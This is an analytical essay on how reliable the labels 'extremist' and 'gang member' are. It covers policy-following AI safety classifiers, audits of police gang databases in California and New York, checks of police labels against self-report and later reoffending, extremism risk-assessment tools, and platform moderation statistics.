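Newer classifiers are built to follow whatever definition the user supplies. OpenAI released two in October 2025, and on its page for the larger one, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, it tells users to "bring your own policy". The user writes the rules, and the model reasons about whether a text breaks them. A ministry could replace Berger's definition with Schmid's in a minute, without collecting new examples or retraining the model.

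OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which a model received several policies at once and had to match the reference label for every one. The larger model did so for 46.3% of texts. This measure is strict, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would match all five only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't explain who set the reference labels. It says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

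*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests the skills involved separately. It pairs 1,000 conversations with policies at three levels of difficulty, and the model must name exactly the rules that each conversation breaks. At the first level, each rule stands alone. The second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrites everything in invented concepts so that a model cannot rely on its existing ideas about harm.

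| Policies matched exactly | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Models released since then may well do better. The reference labels came from a majority vote of other language models, and human experts checked only a sample of them. But the errors are relevant to extremism. Models often reacted to a keyword without checking who was speaking or whether the speaker agreed, and the same mistake could lead Gemma to flag a news report or an objection to extremism. The models also applied exceptions to cases they didn't cover, which matters because the full UK definition depends on exceptions, such as those for lawful protest and for parties that seek constitutional change by democratic means.

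The third column matters most for a word like "extremism", which a model has already learned a great deal about. Nikolaev and Mattheis suspect that Qwen 2.5 has its own stable criteria for extremism, which don't quite match the definitions it was given. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested for this kind of behavior directly in *LPG*. They took texts that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy, so that the correct answer became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a small model trained to follow policies, changed its answer in only 36% of cases. A general model half its size did so in 64%, or 82% if it reasoned first. Reordering the rules, which should make no difference, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

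A classifier's score under a single policy cannot show whether it follows that policy, because a model that ignores the policy will still be right whenever its default labels match the policy's. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks typically use one fixed policy, and it tests models on policies they were not trained on. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) goes further by including images whose correct label changes with the policy. An equivalent test for extremism would use documents that fall under either the UK definition or Berger's but not both, and people would label each document under both definitions.

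### What supplying the definition solves

Anyone can read a definition written into the classifier's input, whereas one that exists only in thousands of training labels is nearly impossible to inspect. An evaluator can also report exactly which wording a score is based on. The mistaken date in the Dolma study was easy to find because Nikolaev and Mattheis printed their prompts.

Much of the dispute, though, becomes a dispute about the policy. The annotation experiments showed that people who share a definition can still disagree about what it covers, especially when it uses phrases as vague as "hatred or intolerance". More detail would reduce this disagreement, as it did in Röttger's experiment, but each added detail is also a decision by the policy's writer about what counts as extremism. If a ministry deleted the exception for lawful protest, a model that followed the new text perfectly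 would flag more protesters and still score 100% against that text.

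## What audits of gang databases found

Police gang lists also use written definitions, which officers apply by hand. A police force that wants software to recognize gang members would probably use the names already on its list as reference labels. Official reviewers have examined two American lists in detail: CalGang, which police agencies across California share, and the New York Police Department's Criminal Group Database.

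### How a name goes on a list and comes off it

The CalGang database listed more than 150,000 people in November 2015. According to the California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016), agencies could list someone as a gang member if the person met two of ten criteria. Agencies cited an admission of membership in 58% of initial entries, being seen with documented gang members in 44%, and gang tattoos in 43%. Other criteria included wearing gang clothing and spending time in gang areas. An admission alone was enough if the person made it in the interview that jails use to decide where to house new prisoners. Such an admission may be weak evidence in some cases, since a prisoner who doesn't belong to a gang could still name one to avoid sharing a cell with its rivals.

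An entry expired after five years, but the five years began again whenever an agency added another criterion. Someone who had left a gang but still lived among its members could therefore stay on the list as long as officers kept recording them together.

Under the rules in NYPD's *Criminal Group Database* (2026), New York police can add someone to the database if the person acknowledges membership to an officer or on their own social media account. They can also add someone if, during an investigation, they reasonably believe the person is a member and at least two "independent and reliable sources" identify the person as one. These sources can be other police officers. Staff must enter each name by hand.

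Police review each entry after two years if the person was under 18, and after three years if not. They must then remove the name unless the person

- has been arrested for a violent crime, for possessing a weapon or for a crime that furthered the group's activities,
- is on parole or probation, or
- is in custody.

Most of these conditions have little to do with current membership. A man who has left his gang but is on probation for an old offense stays on the list, while an active member who avoids arrest comes off it. Until the first review, the label mostly reflects that someone acknowledged membership or that officers vouched for it. After the review, it mostly reflects recent trouble with the law, so a model trained on the whole list would learn a mixture of the two.

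### Missing evidence in CalGang

The California auditor chose 25 people listed by each of four agencies and looked for the arrest reports, field notes and other documents behind their entries. The agencies lacked adequate support for listing 13 of the 100 people, and for 131 (23%) of the 563 criteria recorded across all 100. Many people had several criteria recorded, so they could still qualify if one was unsupported.

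| Criterion | Entries checked | Without adequate support |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted membership | 136 | 31 (23%) |
| Gang tattoos | 104 | 16 (15%) |
| Seen with documented gang members | 98 | 28 (29%) |
| Arrested for an offense consistent with gang activity | 70 | 29 (41%) |
| Seen in gang areas | 63 | 6 (10%) |
| Admission in a jail housing interview | 35 | 3 (9%) |
| Gang clothing | 33 | 7 (21%) |
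| Gang symbols or hand signs | 12 | 3 (25%) |
| Named by a reliable informant | 11 | 8 (73%) |
| Named by an untested informant | 1 | 0 |

Sonoma County lacked support for including 7 of the 25 people reviewed, while Santa Clara County lacked it for only 1. Because the auditor reviewed the same number of people from each agency, whatever its size, the 13% figure is not an estimate for CalGang as a whole.

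Some of the 31 unsupported admissions recorded the opposite of what the person had said. Sonoma listed one man for admitting gang membership when he was booked into jail and for an arrest "consistent with gang activity". According to the files, he had told the jail that he was not in a gang, and the arrest was for resisting arrest. The auditor also describes a second man listed by Sonoma, who had told jail staff that he was not currently a member and had asked not to be housed with the gang. The only criterion with any support in his entry was being seen with gang members, and the support was that an officer had seen him in the garage of a house that a documented member had left.

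Some of the agencies' replies to the auditor were circular, treating the belief that someone was a gang member as evidence that they were one. When the auditor questioned whether possessing ammunition was a gang offense, Sonoma's administrator answered that "possession of ammunition by a gang member is a gang crime". Los Angeles had listed someone based on a reliable informant, but the file didn't mention an informant. Its administrator explained that the reliable source was the officer making the decision.

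The auditor also checked nine of the groups that agencies had entered as gangs. CalGang required a gang to have at least three members, a common name, sign or symbol, and a pattern of criminal activity. For only one of the nine could the agencies prove that the group had met these requirements before they entered it. When the auditor followed up, however, the other groups met the definition, so the agencies may have been right about them but not kept the proof.

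Two of the auditor's findings are mainly about data-entry errors. CalGang included 42 people who were less than a year old when agencies added them, according to their recorded birth dates, most likely because of wrong dates. Of these, 28 were recorded as having admitted being gang members. Another 628 people had removal dates beyond the five-year limit, including 257 whose entries would have lasted more than a century. One criterion was dated 9992, which would have kept the person in the database until 9997. A mistyped date doesn't make someone less likely to be a gang member, but it can keep their name in the database long after any evidence is out of date.

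California has changed the rules since 2016. The legislature put the state's Department of Justice in charge of CalGang, as the auditor had recommended. By 2023, state law set a minimum age of 13 for being listed, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *An Investigation into NYPD's Criminal Group Database* (2023). Police also had to give a minor and a parent the evidence before listing the minor, and decide any appeal within 60 days. The auditor's error rates describe the old system and shouldn't be quoted as current.

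### New York's two reviews

The Department of Investigation, which includes the police force's inspector general, read the files of 494 people whom NYPD had added to its gang database between 2018 and 2022. Police had listed 136 of them at least partly because two sources had identified them as gang members. In 10 of these cases the form named no source, and in 27 it named only one. The only reason given in some files was that the person had been identified through social media. In others, officers had treated certain emojis, or a photograph with known gang members, as an admission of gang membership.

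At that time New York also had a checklist of six signs, and any two were enough to add someone to its gang database. One sign was frequent presence at a known gang location, and police had sometimes counted people's own homes as such locations. The Department of Investigation found two minors who were in the database partly because they frequented the public housing where they lived.

The NYPD abolished the checklist in October 2023. Of the 16,141 people on the list in December 2022, 1,933 had qualified only under the checklist, according to a table in the 2023 review (the review's text says 1,099, but only the table's figures add up). The NYPD rejected a recommendation to recheck everyone promptly, and its regular reviews don't reassess people against the entry criteria, so someone who had qualified only under the checklist could remain on the list.

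In October 2025, the New York City Department of Investigation published a follow-up, *Update on NYPD's Implementation of DOI's 2023 Criminal Group Database Recommendations*. Its sample of 531 people consisted of 148 whom police had added since the new rules took effect and 383 whose entries had come up for review between 2020 and 2024. Police had added 97 of the 148 based on social media alone, 31 because two sources had identified them, 13 because they had admitted membership to an officer, and 7 based on a combination of social media and sources.

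The 31 entries based only on sources were the weakest. Three officers wrote 19 of them using boilerplate, typically stating that a colleague knew from his work that the person belonged to a certain gang. One officer copied the same statement from the same two detectives at least six times, once leaving in the wrong name. In 4 of the 31 cases, the officer proposing the entry was also one of the two supposedly independent sources.

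Even two different officers may not be independent sources. If both rely on the same rumor or earlier report, the second statement adds almost no evidence that the label is accurate, just as extra annotators who share a stereotype don't make a reference label more accurate. Because the boilerplate omits how either officer knew, it's impossible to check whether they relied on the same source.

The Department of Investigation credited NYPD with improvements. Explanations were more specific than in 2023, all but one of the new entries had received the required approvals, and every entry based on social media included images or links. But the images in the forms were too small for the reviewers to assess, so they relied on the officers' descriptions. The reviewers could confirm that evidence was on file, but not that a post amounted to an admission of gang membership.

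### Late reviews and missing notices

Police had reviewed only 23 of the 379 older entries on time. The delays matter because police most often removed the entries that had waited longest for review.

| Time of review | Entries | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 23 | 2 (9%) |
| Up to 6 months late | 205 | 31 (15%) |
| More than 6 months late | 151 | 64 (42%) |

Some of this difference may come from the stricter renewal rules that took effect in October 2023, because they applied to more of the very late reviews. Before then, police had kept 21 people in the sample on the list only because their social media accounts were still active. According to the 2023 review, a single detective typically had 400 to 450 entries to review each day, which leaves about a minute for each.

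In September 2025, the NYPD found another 3,846 entries that its system had never queued for review, and it removed 3,478 (90%) of them. Until then, an officer who searched for one of these people would still have seen a gang name. The department later reported that no review was more than eight days late.

The NYPD had also agreed to tell parents within 60 days when it listed a child, unless this would interfere with an investigation. It invoked that exception for 53 of the 80 minors among the new entries. The reviewers found no properly documented notification for the other 27, although notes in three files indicated that someone had told the parents. Missing notifications also affect accuracy, because families can't dispute an entry they don't know about. The 2023 review found no evidence that being on the list had harmed anyone, but it acknowledged that people who don't know they are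 listed can hardly report harm.

In a January 2026 letter, NYPD (2026) accepted all 13 new recommendations, including requiring real explanations from sources, no longer counting the nominating officer as a source, having a supervisor check renewals, and publishing yearly figures. Its revised policy, dated February 4, includes the two rules about sources but doesn't mention the supervisor's check. The inspector general's *Twelfth Annual Report* (2026) classifies the recommendations as accepted in principle. The 2027 report is due to assess whether police have carried them out.

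### What a shrinking list does to a model's score

New York's list fell from 16,141 people in December 2022 to 8,563 in October 2025, a drop of 47%. (The 39% in the Department of Investigation's press release counts from June 2024, when the list had 13,989 people.)

Suppose a model flagged exactly the 16,141 people on the 2022 list. Measured against that list, its precision and recall would both be 100%. Measured against the 2025 list of 8,563 people, the same model's precision would be at most 53% (8,563 / 16,141), and only if everyone on the 2025 list had also been on the 2022 list. If 500 of those 8,563 people had been added since 2022, the model would find the other 8,063, for a precision of 50% and a recall of 94%.

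A model that matched the 2025 list perfectly would also do badly against the 2022 list, with a recall of at most 53%. Overall accuracy would again hide the difference, because the two lists can match for 99.9% of the city's residents.

Dating the labels helps much less here than it normally would for a category that people enter and leave, because the date of removal is the date on which police processed the file. In September 2025, NYPD removed 3,478 people from its forgotten backlog, a number equivalent to 64% of the list's net decline after June 2024. Some may have left their gangs years earlier, some may never have belonged, and others may still be members who had not been arrested.

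For the same reason, the length of the newer list doesn't show that it is more accurate. Removing people without recent arrests probably removes many former members, which would raise precision, but it also removes active members who haven't been arrested recently, which would lower recall. The size of each effect depends on who really belongs to a gang, which can't be determined from the files.

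### Chicago, Boston and London

Chicago's inspector general reported in 2019 that the police had designated more than 134,000 people as gang members on arrest cards. For over 15,000 of them, the cards gave neither a specific gang nor a reason.

Boston's police used a points system that labelled anyone with ten points a verified gang member. Each recorded contact with a known member could add two points, so five sightings with the same friend could be enough. In *Ortiz v. Garland* (2022), a deportation case, a federal appeals court held that immigration judges should not have relied on a label produced this way. The young man had collected most of his points by being seen with other teenagers. Although the system produced a precise total, nobody had established that ten points meant membership, or that a fifth sighting with a friend was new evidence rather than the same fact recorded again.

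London's Gangs Matrix scored each person it listed for risk of violence. Britain's data protection regulator found in 2018 that the Matrix did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders, and the Metropolitan Police stopped using it in 2024. A model trained on such a list could learn to flag victims of gang crime.

### Supported entries and true entries

These audits mostly test whether police followed their own rules and kept evidence. An entry without evidence gives an evaluator no reason to trust the label. Such an entry can still be true, as the groups that lacked paperwork in California illustrate, and police can also have evidence for an entry that is false.

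In the California sample, 87 of 100 people had adequate support. If 80 of these 87 and 10 of the other 13 were really gang members, the list's precision for this sample would be 90%. If only 40 of the 87 and 2 of the 13 were members, it would be 42%. The auditor's finding would be the same in both cases, so it does not show that the false positive rate was 13% or that the 87 supported labels were correct.

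The auditor generally accepted what officers had written. If a report described a tattoo or a style of dress as gang-related, the auditor counted it as support without asking whether the officer had interpreted it correctly. This was reasonable, since auditors could not reconstruct thousands of street encounters, but such an audit would miss the kind of misreadings that Patton's study of Chicago tweets found among outsiders. It would also miss dishonesty, because a database entry based on a false report would match the report. In July 2020, after prosecutors charged three Los Angeles officers with falsifying the cards on which police record street interviews, California's attorney general cut off access to CalGang records that their department had created.

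The California audit and both reviews of New York's list were also selective, so they can't provide an estimate of recall. The California State Auditor did not test whether CalGang was complete.

Police don't officially treat database entries as settled facts. NYPD calls an entry "simply an investigative lead", and CalGang's rules told agencies to rely on the underlying documents instead. People easily forget these warnings. The California auditor found at least four appeal cases that referred to CalGang to support expert opinions on gang membership, and three agencies that had used it to screen people for jobs or military service. A developer who used the list as training data would also be treating entries as facts, but on a larger scale, because the model would receive the labels without the underlying documents.

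### What the racial composition proves

In December 2022, 70% of the people on New York's list were Black, 29% were Hispanic and fewer than 1% were white. On California's list in 2015, 65% were Hispanic, 21% were Black and 8% were white. Critics of New York's list say the selection is racially biased. The NYPD has consistently said the list reflects who belongs to gangs in the city.

The New York figures show that the burden of being listed, including by mistake, falls almost entirely on Black and Hispanic people. They don't show whether this is because nearly all gang members in the city are Black or Hispanic, or whether police rarely look for white groups that share a name and commit crimes together. The list would look the same in either case, so telling the two apart would require data about people who are not on it.

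Comparing the list with the city's population doesn't solve the problem, because gang membership may not be spread evenly across the population. Amnesty International made a better comparison for London in 2018, reporting that 78% of the people on the Gangs Matrix were Black, compared with 27% of those whom police had identified as responsible for serious youth violence. Violence alone can't easily explain that gap. However, the 27% also comes from police records, and violent offending is not the same as gang membership.

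In the New York data, 12% of the Black people listed, 11% of the Hispanic people and 9% of the white people had qualified only under the abolished checklist, although the last figure represents just 9 of 104 people. Police therefore don't seem to have relied on the checklist much more for one group than for another. But this comparison would miss earlier bias, for example if officers monitored Black teenagers' accounts more closely and so found more posts to count as admissions.

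A fuller test would need an independent judgment of membership for listed and unlisted people of each group, made where possible by reviewers who don't know the person's race or whether police had listed them. It would also need records of whose accounts police monitored and which nominations supervisors rejected. Even then, the answer could depend on the measure. Imagine two groups of 100,000 young people each:

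| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Gang members | 1,600 | 16 |
| People on the list | 1,000 | 10 |
| Listed people who are members | 800 | 8 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Recall | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 0.2% | 0.002% |

Police are equally precise in both groups and find the same share of members. Yet a young person in group A who has nothing to do with gangs is about 100 times as likely to be on the list as one in group B. Defenders of the list could truthfully cite the equal precision, and critics the false positive rates. NYPD has agreed to publish how many entries it adds, renews and removes each year, but those figures would not be enough to calculate either measure.

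## Checking labels against self-report and later conduct

An audit can show that an officer had a reason for writing "gang member" in a file, but not that the person was one. Researchers can also ask the people concerned. Their answers aren't ground truth, since some members will deny belonging to a gang and some teenagers will falsely claim to. But self-reports and police entries are likely to be wrong for different reasons, so agreement between them is better evidence than agreement between two officers.

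### Several traits, several methods

A label can often agree with self-report even when it measures something else. Prison staff might record every difficult prisoner as a gang member, and their records would match the prisoners' own answers fairly often if many difficult prisoners do belong to gangs. The *multitrait-multimethod test* checks for this problem. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and calculate the correlation between every pair of measures. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) A measure passes if it correlates well with other measures of the same trait, and better than with measures of different traits, even those taken by the same method.

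The figures below are invented. They compare gang membership and drug use in two prisons, using staff records and interviews.

| Correlation between | Prison A | Prison B |
|---|---|---|
| Gang membership in records and in interviews | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Drug use in records and in interviews | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Gang membership and drug use, both from records | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Gang membership and drug use, both from interviews | 0.20 | 0.25 |

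Prison A passes this test. In prison B, staff records of gang membership resemble their records of drug use much more than they resemble prisoners' own reports of gang membership. The staff there are probably recording a general impression of which prisoners are troublesome.

### The Texas study

In *Do Prison Administrative and Survey Data Sources Tell the Same Story?*, Pyrooz, Decker and Owens (2019) compared prison records with survey answers from 802 prisoners in Texas. The two sources matched on whether someone was a gang member in 82% of cases, and on which gang in 86%. Gang membership and nearly all the other measures passed the multitrait-multimethod test.

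The researchers also compared gang membership with other information that criminologists take from prison files. Prisoners' answers matched their files on gang membership at least as well as on more episodic matters, but less well than on more durable ones. On nearly every measure, gang members' answers matched their files as often as other prisoners' did, so gang members don't seem to have been unusually unreliable.

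This is the strongest evidence that a label like "gang member" can be valid, but the two sources disagreed about 18% of the prisoners, or roughly 144 people. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, depends on how many prisoners each source counted as members. With 82% agreement, kappa would be 0.64 if both sources counted half the prisoners as members, but 0.44 if both counted a fifth. The sources may also overlap, because Texas staff may have learned of some memberships by asking new prisoners, as California jails do. In that case, the study partly measured whether people give the same answer twice.

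Pyrooz, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested whether gang labels predict reoffending after prison. Current gang members had the highest risk of every type of reoffending. Former members were more likely than non-members to be arrested, but no more likely to be convicted or imprisoned. Official and survey measures of membership gave mostly the same results, although the official ones seemed to predict reoffending more reliably.

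That advantage doesn't necessarily mean the official labels identify members better. Arrests are official records too, and the gang label may attract police attention. The label and the outcome are then measured by the same method, a problem the multitrait-multimethod test is designed to detect.

### From prisons to street lists

A police list may be less accurate than the Texas records, because prison staff can observe the same people every day for months, while an officer on the street might judge a teenager after a few minutes.

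In *Gang Member Definitions, Criteria, and Identification*, Jantz and Pond reviewed the research for California's Department of Justice when it was writing new rules for CalGang, the state's police database of suspected gang members. They found few studies of how accurately police identify young gang members and virtually none about adults, even though people under 18 make up less than 2% of CalGang's records.

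In one study, 265 young people in Chicago reported some gang involvement in a survey, but police had documented only 92 as gang members. Even if all 92 were among the 265, the police records' recall would be only 35%. Most of the 92 reported gang membership, delinquent behavior or both, but this doesn't establish the records' precision, because some may have reported only delinquency.

A second study, from Mesa, Arizona, found that documented gang members had committed more offenses, and more serious ones, than other delinquent youths. Two earlier studies had found little difference. Jantz and Pond conclude that police are adept at identifying people who pose a serious threat. That may be true, but it validates a label for dangerous people rather than one for gang members. Police also have more chances to list someone they arrest often, whether or not that person is in a gang.

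National figures suggest that police miss many young gang members. In *Gang Membership Between Ages 5 and 17 Years in the United States*, Pyrooz and Sweeten (2015) used a survey of young people to estimate that the country had 1,059,000 gang members aged 5 to 17 in 2010. Police agencies' estimates implied about 302,000. Pyrooz and Sweeten suggest that police concentrate on older and more violent members and overlook those who join briefly.

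Different definitions could also explain part of the gap. The survey described a gang as a group that hangs out together, wears gang colors or clothes, and defends its turf by fighting or threats. CalGang also required a pattern of criminal activity, so some groups could count as gangs in the survey but not on a police list.

### How long membership lasts

Pyrooz and Sweeten used a survey that followed a national sample born between 1980 and 1984 and asked about gangs in nine roughly annual interviews. Membership peaked at age 14, when 5% of young people belonged to a gang, and the most common age for joining was 13. Most members left long before adulthood. Extrapolating to 2010, Pyrooz and Sweeten estimate that 401,000 juveniles joined a gang that year and 378,000 left one, equal to about 36% of the average membership.

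This figure can show how quickly a correct label becomes outdated. If members leave at a constant rate of 0.36 a year, the share of a group of members who still belong after *t* years is e^(−0.36*t*). (The share that leaves in the first year is 30%, not 36%, because the group shrinks during the year.)

| Years since a correct entry | Still a member |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 5 | 17% |

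New York's police review a minor's entry after two years. At this rate, half of the entries that were correct at first would be wrong by then. CalGang kept entries for five years, after which about one in six of the initially correct entries would still be correct.

The share of people on a police list who are still in a gang probably falls more slowly than this. The rate of leaving isn't constant, because some people quit within months while committed members stay, and police are more likely to list the committed ones. The estimate of how many juveniles left a gang that year is also rough, ranging from 199,000 to 599,000 depending on sampling error and the researchers' assumptions about missing answers.

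Self-reports also contain errors. In 132 cases, people gave dates of gang membership that conflicted with their earlier denials, and Pyrooz and Sweeten accepted the later answer. That is a lot of conflicting answers for a sample in which 652 people reported having been in a gang as juveniles, and it is a good reason to treat an interview as a second measure of membership rather than as proof of who was a member.

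### Tools for predicting extremist violence

Researchers who study extremists have put much of their effort into predicting violence. Most of their tools rely on *structured professional judgment*, in which an assessor rates a person on a fixed list of factors and then makes an overall judgment instead of adding up points. The Extremism Risk Guidelines (ERG22+), used in the criminal justice system of England and Wales, have 22 factors. According to *The structural properties of the Extremism Risk Guidelines*, the tool's developers based it on case studies and the limited theory available.

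VERA-2R, which Australia uses, has 34 main factors, including grievances, contact with violent extremists and planning an attack, as well as protective factors such as rejecting violence. The assessor then rates the person's overall risk, typically as low, moderate or high. This rating can have serious consequences because Australian courts can order people convicted of terrorism to remain in detention or under supervision after their sentences end. These orders are based on predictions of future offending (National Legal Aid, 2023).

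Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, reviewed 20 studies, published up to the end of 2021, of six such tools. All the studies applied the tools to people whose outcomes were already known, instead of assessing people first and waiting to see what they did. They therefore measured what the reviewers call "postdictive" validity. An assessor who knows that a man carried out an attack may easily find warning signs in his past.

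Agreement among assessors also depended on the setting. Two experienced researchers who rated 50 cases with ERG22+ had a kappa of 0.93. When 33 trained practitioners rated two cases, kappa was 0.47 for one and 0.59 for the other.

Two Australian studies tested VERA-2R. Corner and Taylor ran an experiment at the Australian National University for the Department of Home Affairs, reported in *Testing the Reliability, Validity and Equity of Terrorism Risk Assessment Instruments*. They wrote or collected case descriptions of one to four pages about violent extremists, non-violent extremists and other people, leaving out any violent or terrorist acts. Thirty assessors, including novices, experts and trained users, then rated the cases with VERA-2R or Radar, an Australian tool.

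In *Testing the application of violent extremism risk assessment*, Belton and Cherney (2024) separately rated 50 well-documented Australian extremists, using an average of 29 sources per person. Both had taken the official training course.

| | Corner and Taylor | Belton and Cherney |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the factors | 0.24 (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.86 (intraclass correlation) |
| Violent extremists rated high risk | 60% | 57% |
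| Other people rated low risk | 64% | 69% |
| ROC AUC | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two studies used different measures of agreement, both with a maximum of 1, and agreement was much higher in one study than in the other. Yet the tool separated violent extremists from other people about equally badly in both. Both confidence intervals for the ROC AUC include 0.5, the value for random guessing. Evidently, two colleagues with the same training and extensive files can agree on nearly everything and still not predict violence.

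All 50 people in Belton and Cherney's sample scored at least moderate on commitment to an ideology that justifies violence, but 13 of them had neither attempted nor planned any violence. The label "extremist" was correct for everyone in the sample but did not indicate who would turn to violence.

Other characteristics may be more useful. *More alike than unlike?* (2026) compared violent and non-violent extremist offenders among 163 men in English and Welsh prisons. The violent offenders were more likely to have been violent before, but the differences varied by ideology. Violent Islamist offenders were more likely than non-violent ones to endorse violence, while violent right-wing offenders stood out for antisocial behavior and earlier violence.

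### How the Australian government responded

The Department of Home Affairs published Corner and Taylor's findings only in 2023, after a freedom of information request. According to a Guardian Australia report reposted by the AI Incident Database, the government had continued to use VERA-2R without telling offenders' lawyers, its own experts or New South Wales, which relied on the tool to seek post-sentence orders, about the study.

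One of the offenders was Abdul Nacer Benbrika. AUSPUBLAW's *That funny feeling in Division 105A of the Criminal Code* (2024) recounts that the judge in his case, Justice Hollingworth, strongly criticized the government for withholding the study and referred the matter to the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, an official who reviews terrorism laws. The Monitor, Jake Blight, replied that a separate independent reviewer should examine the officials' conduct. Shanahan's *Brandis era terror laws ripe for parody* (2023) reported that an earlier Monitor, Grant Donaldson, had already recommended abolishing continuing detention orders.

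Corner and Taylor point out that their experiment on VERA-2R differed from real assessments, and that a tool with weak predictive validity can still help staff plan how to manage an offender. But this is a poor defense of using VERA-2R to justify detention, which depends on the prediction being right.

### Why later violence is a difficult test

A better study would assess people now and follow them for years, but few would commit the offense in question. *Recidivism After Terrorism Convictions in Belgium* (Vande Velde and Mine, 2026) covers 407 people convicted of terrorism since 2006. By late 2024, courts had convicted 76 of them (18.7%) of a new offense, most often a traffic violation, but only 10 (2.5%) of another terrorism offense. Most other studies find terrorism reoffending rates between 1% and 5%.

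Ten cases are too few to estimate recall precisely. If a tool had flagged 6 of those 10 people, its estimated recall would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88%.

Precision also falls sharply when the outcome is rare. In Belton and Cherney's sample, 84% of the people rated high risk were violent, but so were 74% of the whole sample. If the tool worked equally well on 1,000 convicted terrorists, of whom 25 would reoffend, it would flag 14 of the 25 and about 302 of the other 975, for a precision of under 5%.

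The true rate of reoffending may be higher than the recorded one. Vande Velde and Mine note that people can offend undetected or continue terrorist activity abroad. Belgium's criminal records also don't show when someone was in prison, so those years count as years without a new offense.

Later conduct can also make a tool look less accurate than it is when authorities act on its ratings. Suppose a tool rates 100 of 1,000 offenders as high risk. Without intervention, 20 of these 100 would commit violence, as would 18 of the other 900. The authorities detain or closely supervise the 100 and stop 18 of the 20 who would have been violent. An evaluator then finds that 2% of each group was violent and concludes that the tool is worthless, although the people it rated as high risk were ten times as likely as the others to commit violence without intervention.

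Closer surveillance of high scorers can cause the opposite error. Police uncover offenses among them that they would miss among low scorers, which makes the tool look more accurate than it is. Comparing detained offenders with those a court released would help only if the two groups were otherwise similar, but courts presumably try to release the less dangerous ones.

### Replacing affiliation with conduct

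Because it is hard to establish who is an extremist or a gang member, an evaluator might prefer to drop the label and predict later conduct. Whether someone carried out an attack is usually a matter of fact, so people who disagree about what extremism means can still agree on that.

Scoring a gang-membership classifier against later violence changes the question from who is a member to who will be violent. In a hypothetical city district with 1,000 young men, 100 are gang members. Over the next five years, 20 of the members and 45 of the others commit a violent crime. A classifier that labeled every man's membership correctly would have a precision of 20% and a recall of 31% (20 of 65) if an evaluator scored it against violence. Those figures would not be evidence that it was wrong about membership. Similarly, a classifier that predicted the violence perfectly would miss 80 of the 100 gang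 members.

The outcome used to check a disputed label can also depend on that label. In the Belgian study, 83% of the people had originally been convicted as leaders or members of a terrorist group. A new terrorism conviction may therefore be for membership again, which depends on which groups the law counts as terrorist. To avoid this, an evaluator would have to count only specific acts, such as attacks and attempted attacks, which are even rarer than new terrorism convictions.

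The right target depends on the reason for the decision. If a government detains people because it expects them to be violent, it should have to show that its ratings predict violence, not just that the people it detains hold extreme views. If it revokes a student's visa for supporting Hamas, whether the student is later violent or peaceful doesn't show whether the label was correct.

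## What platforms' figures on terrorist content show

Large social media platforms apply terrorism labels far more often than police or visa officials do, and they publish statistics on this work. Most of these statistics count the platform's actions, such as how many posts it removed and how many it later restored. Their usefulness for judging accuracy depends on which step of the process they come from.

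### The path of a post

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes the main steps in moderating posts. Software compares uploads with text, images and videos that Meta has already found to break its rules, and typically removes exact or nearly exact copies. Classifiers estimate how likely other posts are to break a rule. Depending on the result, the system removes a post, shows it to fewer people, leaves it alone or passes it to a human reviewer. Reviewers also handle posts that users report. The author of a removed post can usually appeal to Meta, and then sometimes to the Oversight Board, a panel that Meta created to review its decisions.

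Matching applies an earlier decision to new copies of the same content. After the 2019 Christchurch attack, Facebook reported removing about 1.5 million copies of the gunman's video in 24 hours. Hardly anyone would dispute those removals, but they provide almost no evidence of how well Facebook judges a post it hasn't seen before. If a moderator wrongly labels a news clip, matching can also remove every copy of it.

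Reviewers' decisions also become training labels for Meta's classifiers. If reviewers share a misreading, the software can learn it and the two will agree.

| Step | Published figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Proactive rate: the share of posts acted on that the platform found before a user reported them | Posts that nobody found |
| Removal | Number of removals, and the share made automatically | Whether the removals were right |
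| Recheck of removals | Precision | Posts the platform missed |
| Appeal | Numbers of appeals and restorations | Mistakes that nobody appealed |
| Review of a sample of views | Prevalence: the share of views that went to violating posts | Violating posts that few people saw |

### Figures from Facebook, YouTube and TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report on their moderation at least every six months. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the reports should include the accuracy and error rate of automated systems.

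The table combines EU figures from Meta's report, Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) and, for TikTok, the trade publication Social Media Today.

| | Facebook | YouTube | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January to June 2025 | January to June 2025 | July to December 2025 |
| Category | Dangerous individuals and organizations | Promotion of violence and violent extremism | All rule violations |
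| Posts acted on | 511,211 | 11,099,450 | About 112 million |
| Role of automation | Made 71% of removals | Detected 99% of violations acted on, across all categories | Made 93.8% of removals without human review |
| Evidence of errors | 35,083 restorations after appeal | No error rate for this category | Checks confirmed 97.6% of automated decisions |

YouTube's count is 22 times Facebook's, but the two cover different things, so they can't be used to compare how much terrorist content each platform has. YouTube's count includes restrictions as well as removals, and its category includes promoting violence unrelated to terrorism. Facebook's category covers organized hate and crime as well as terrorism. TikTok's figures combine all its rules, so they could stay the same even if its terrorism classifier became much worse.

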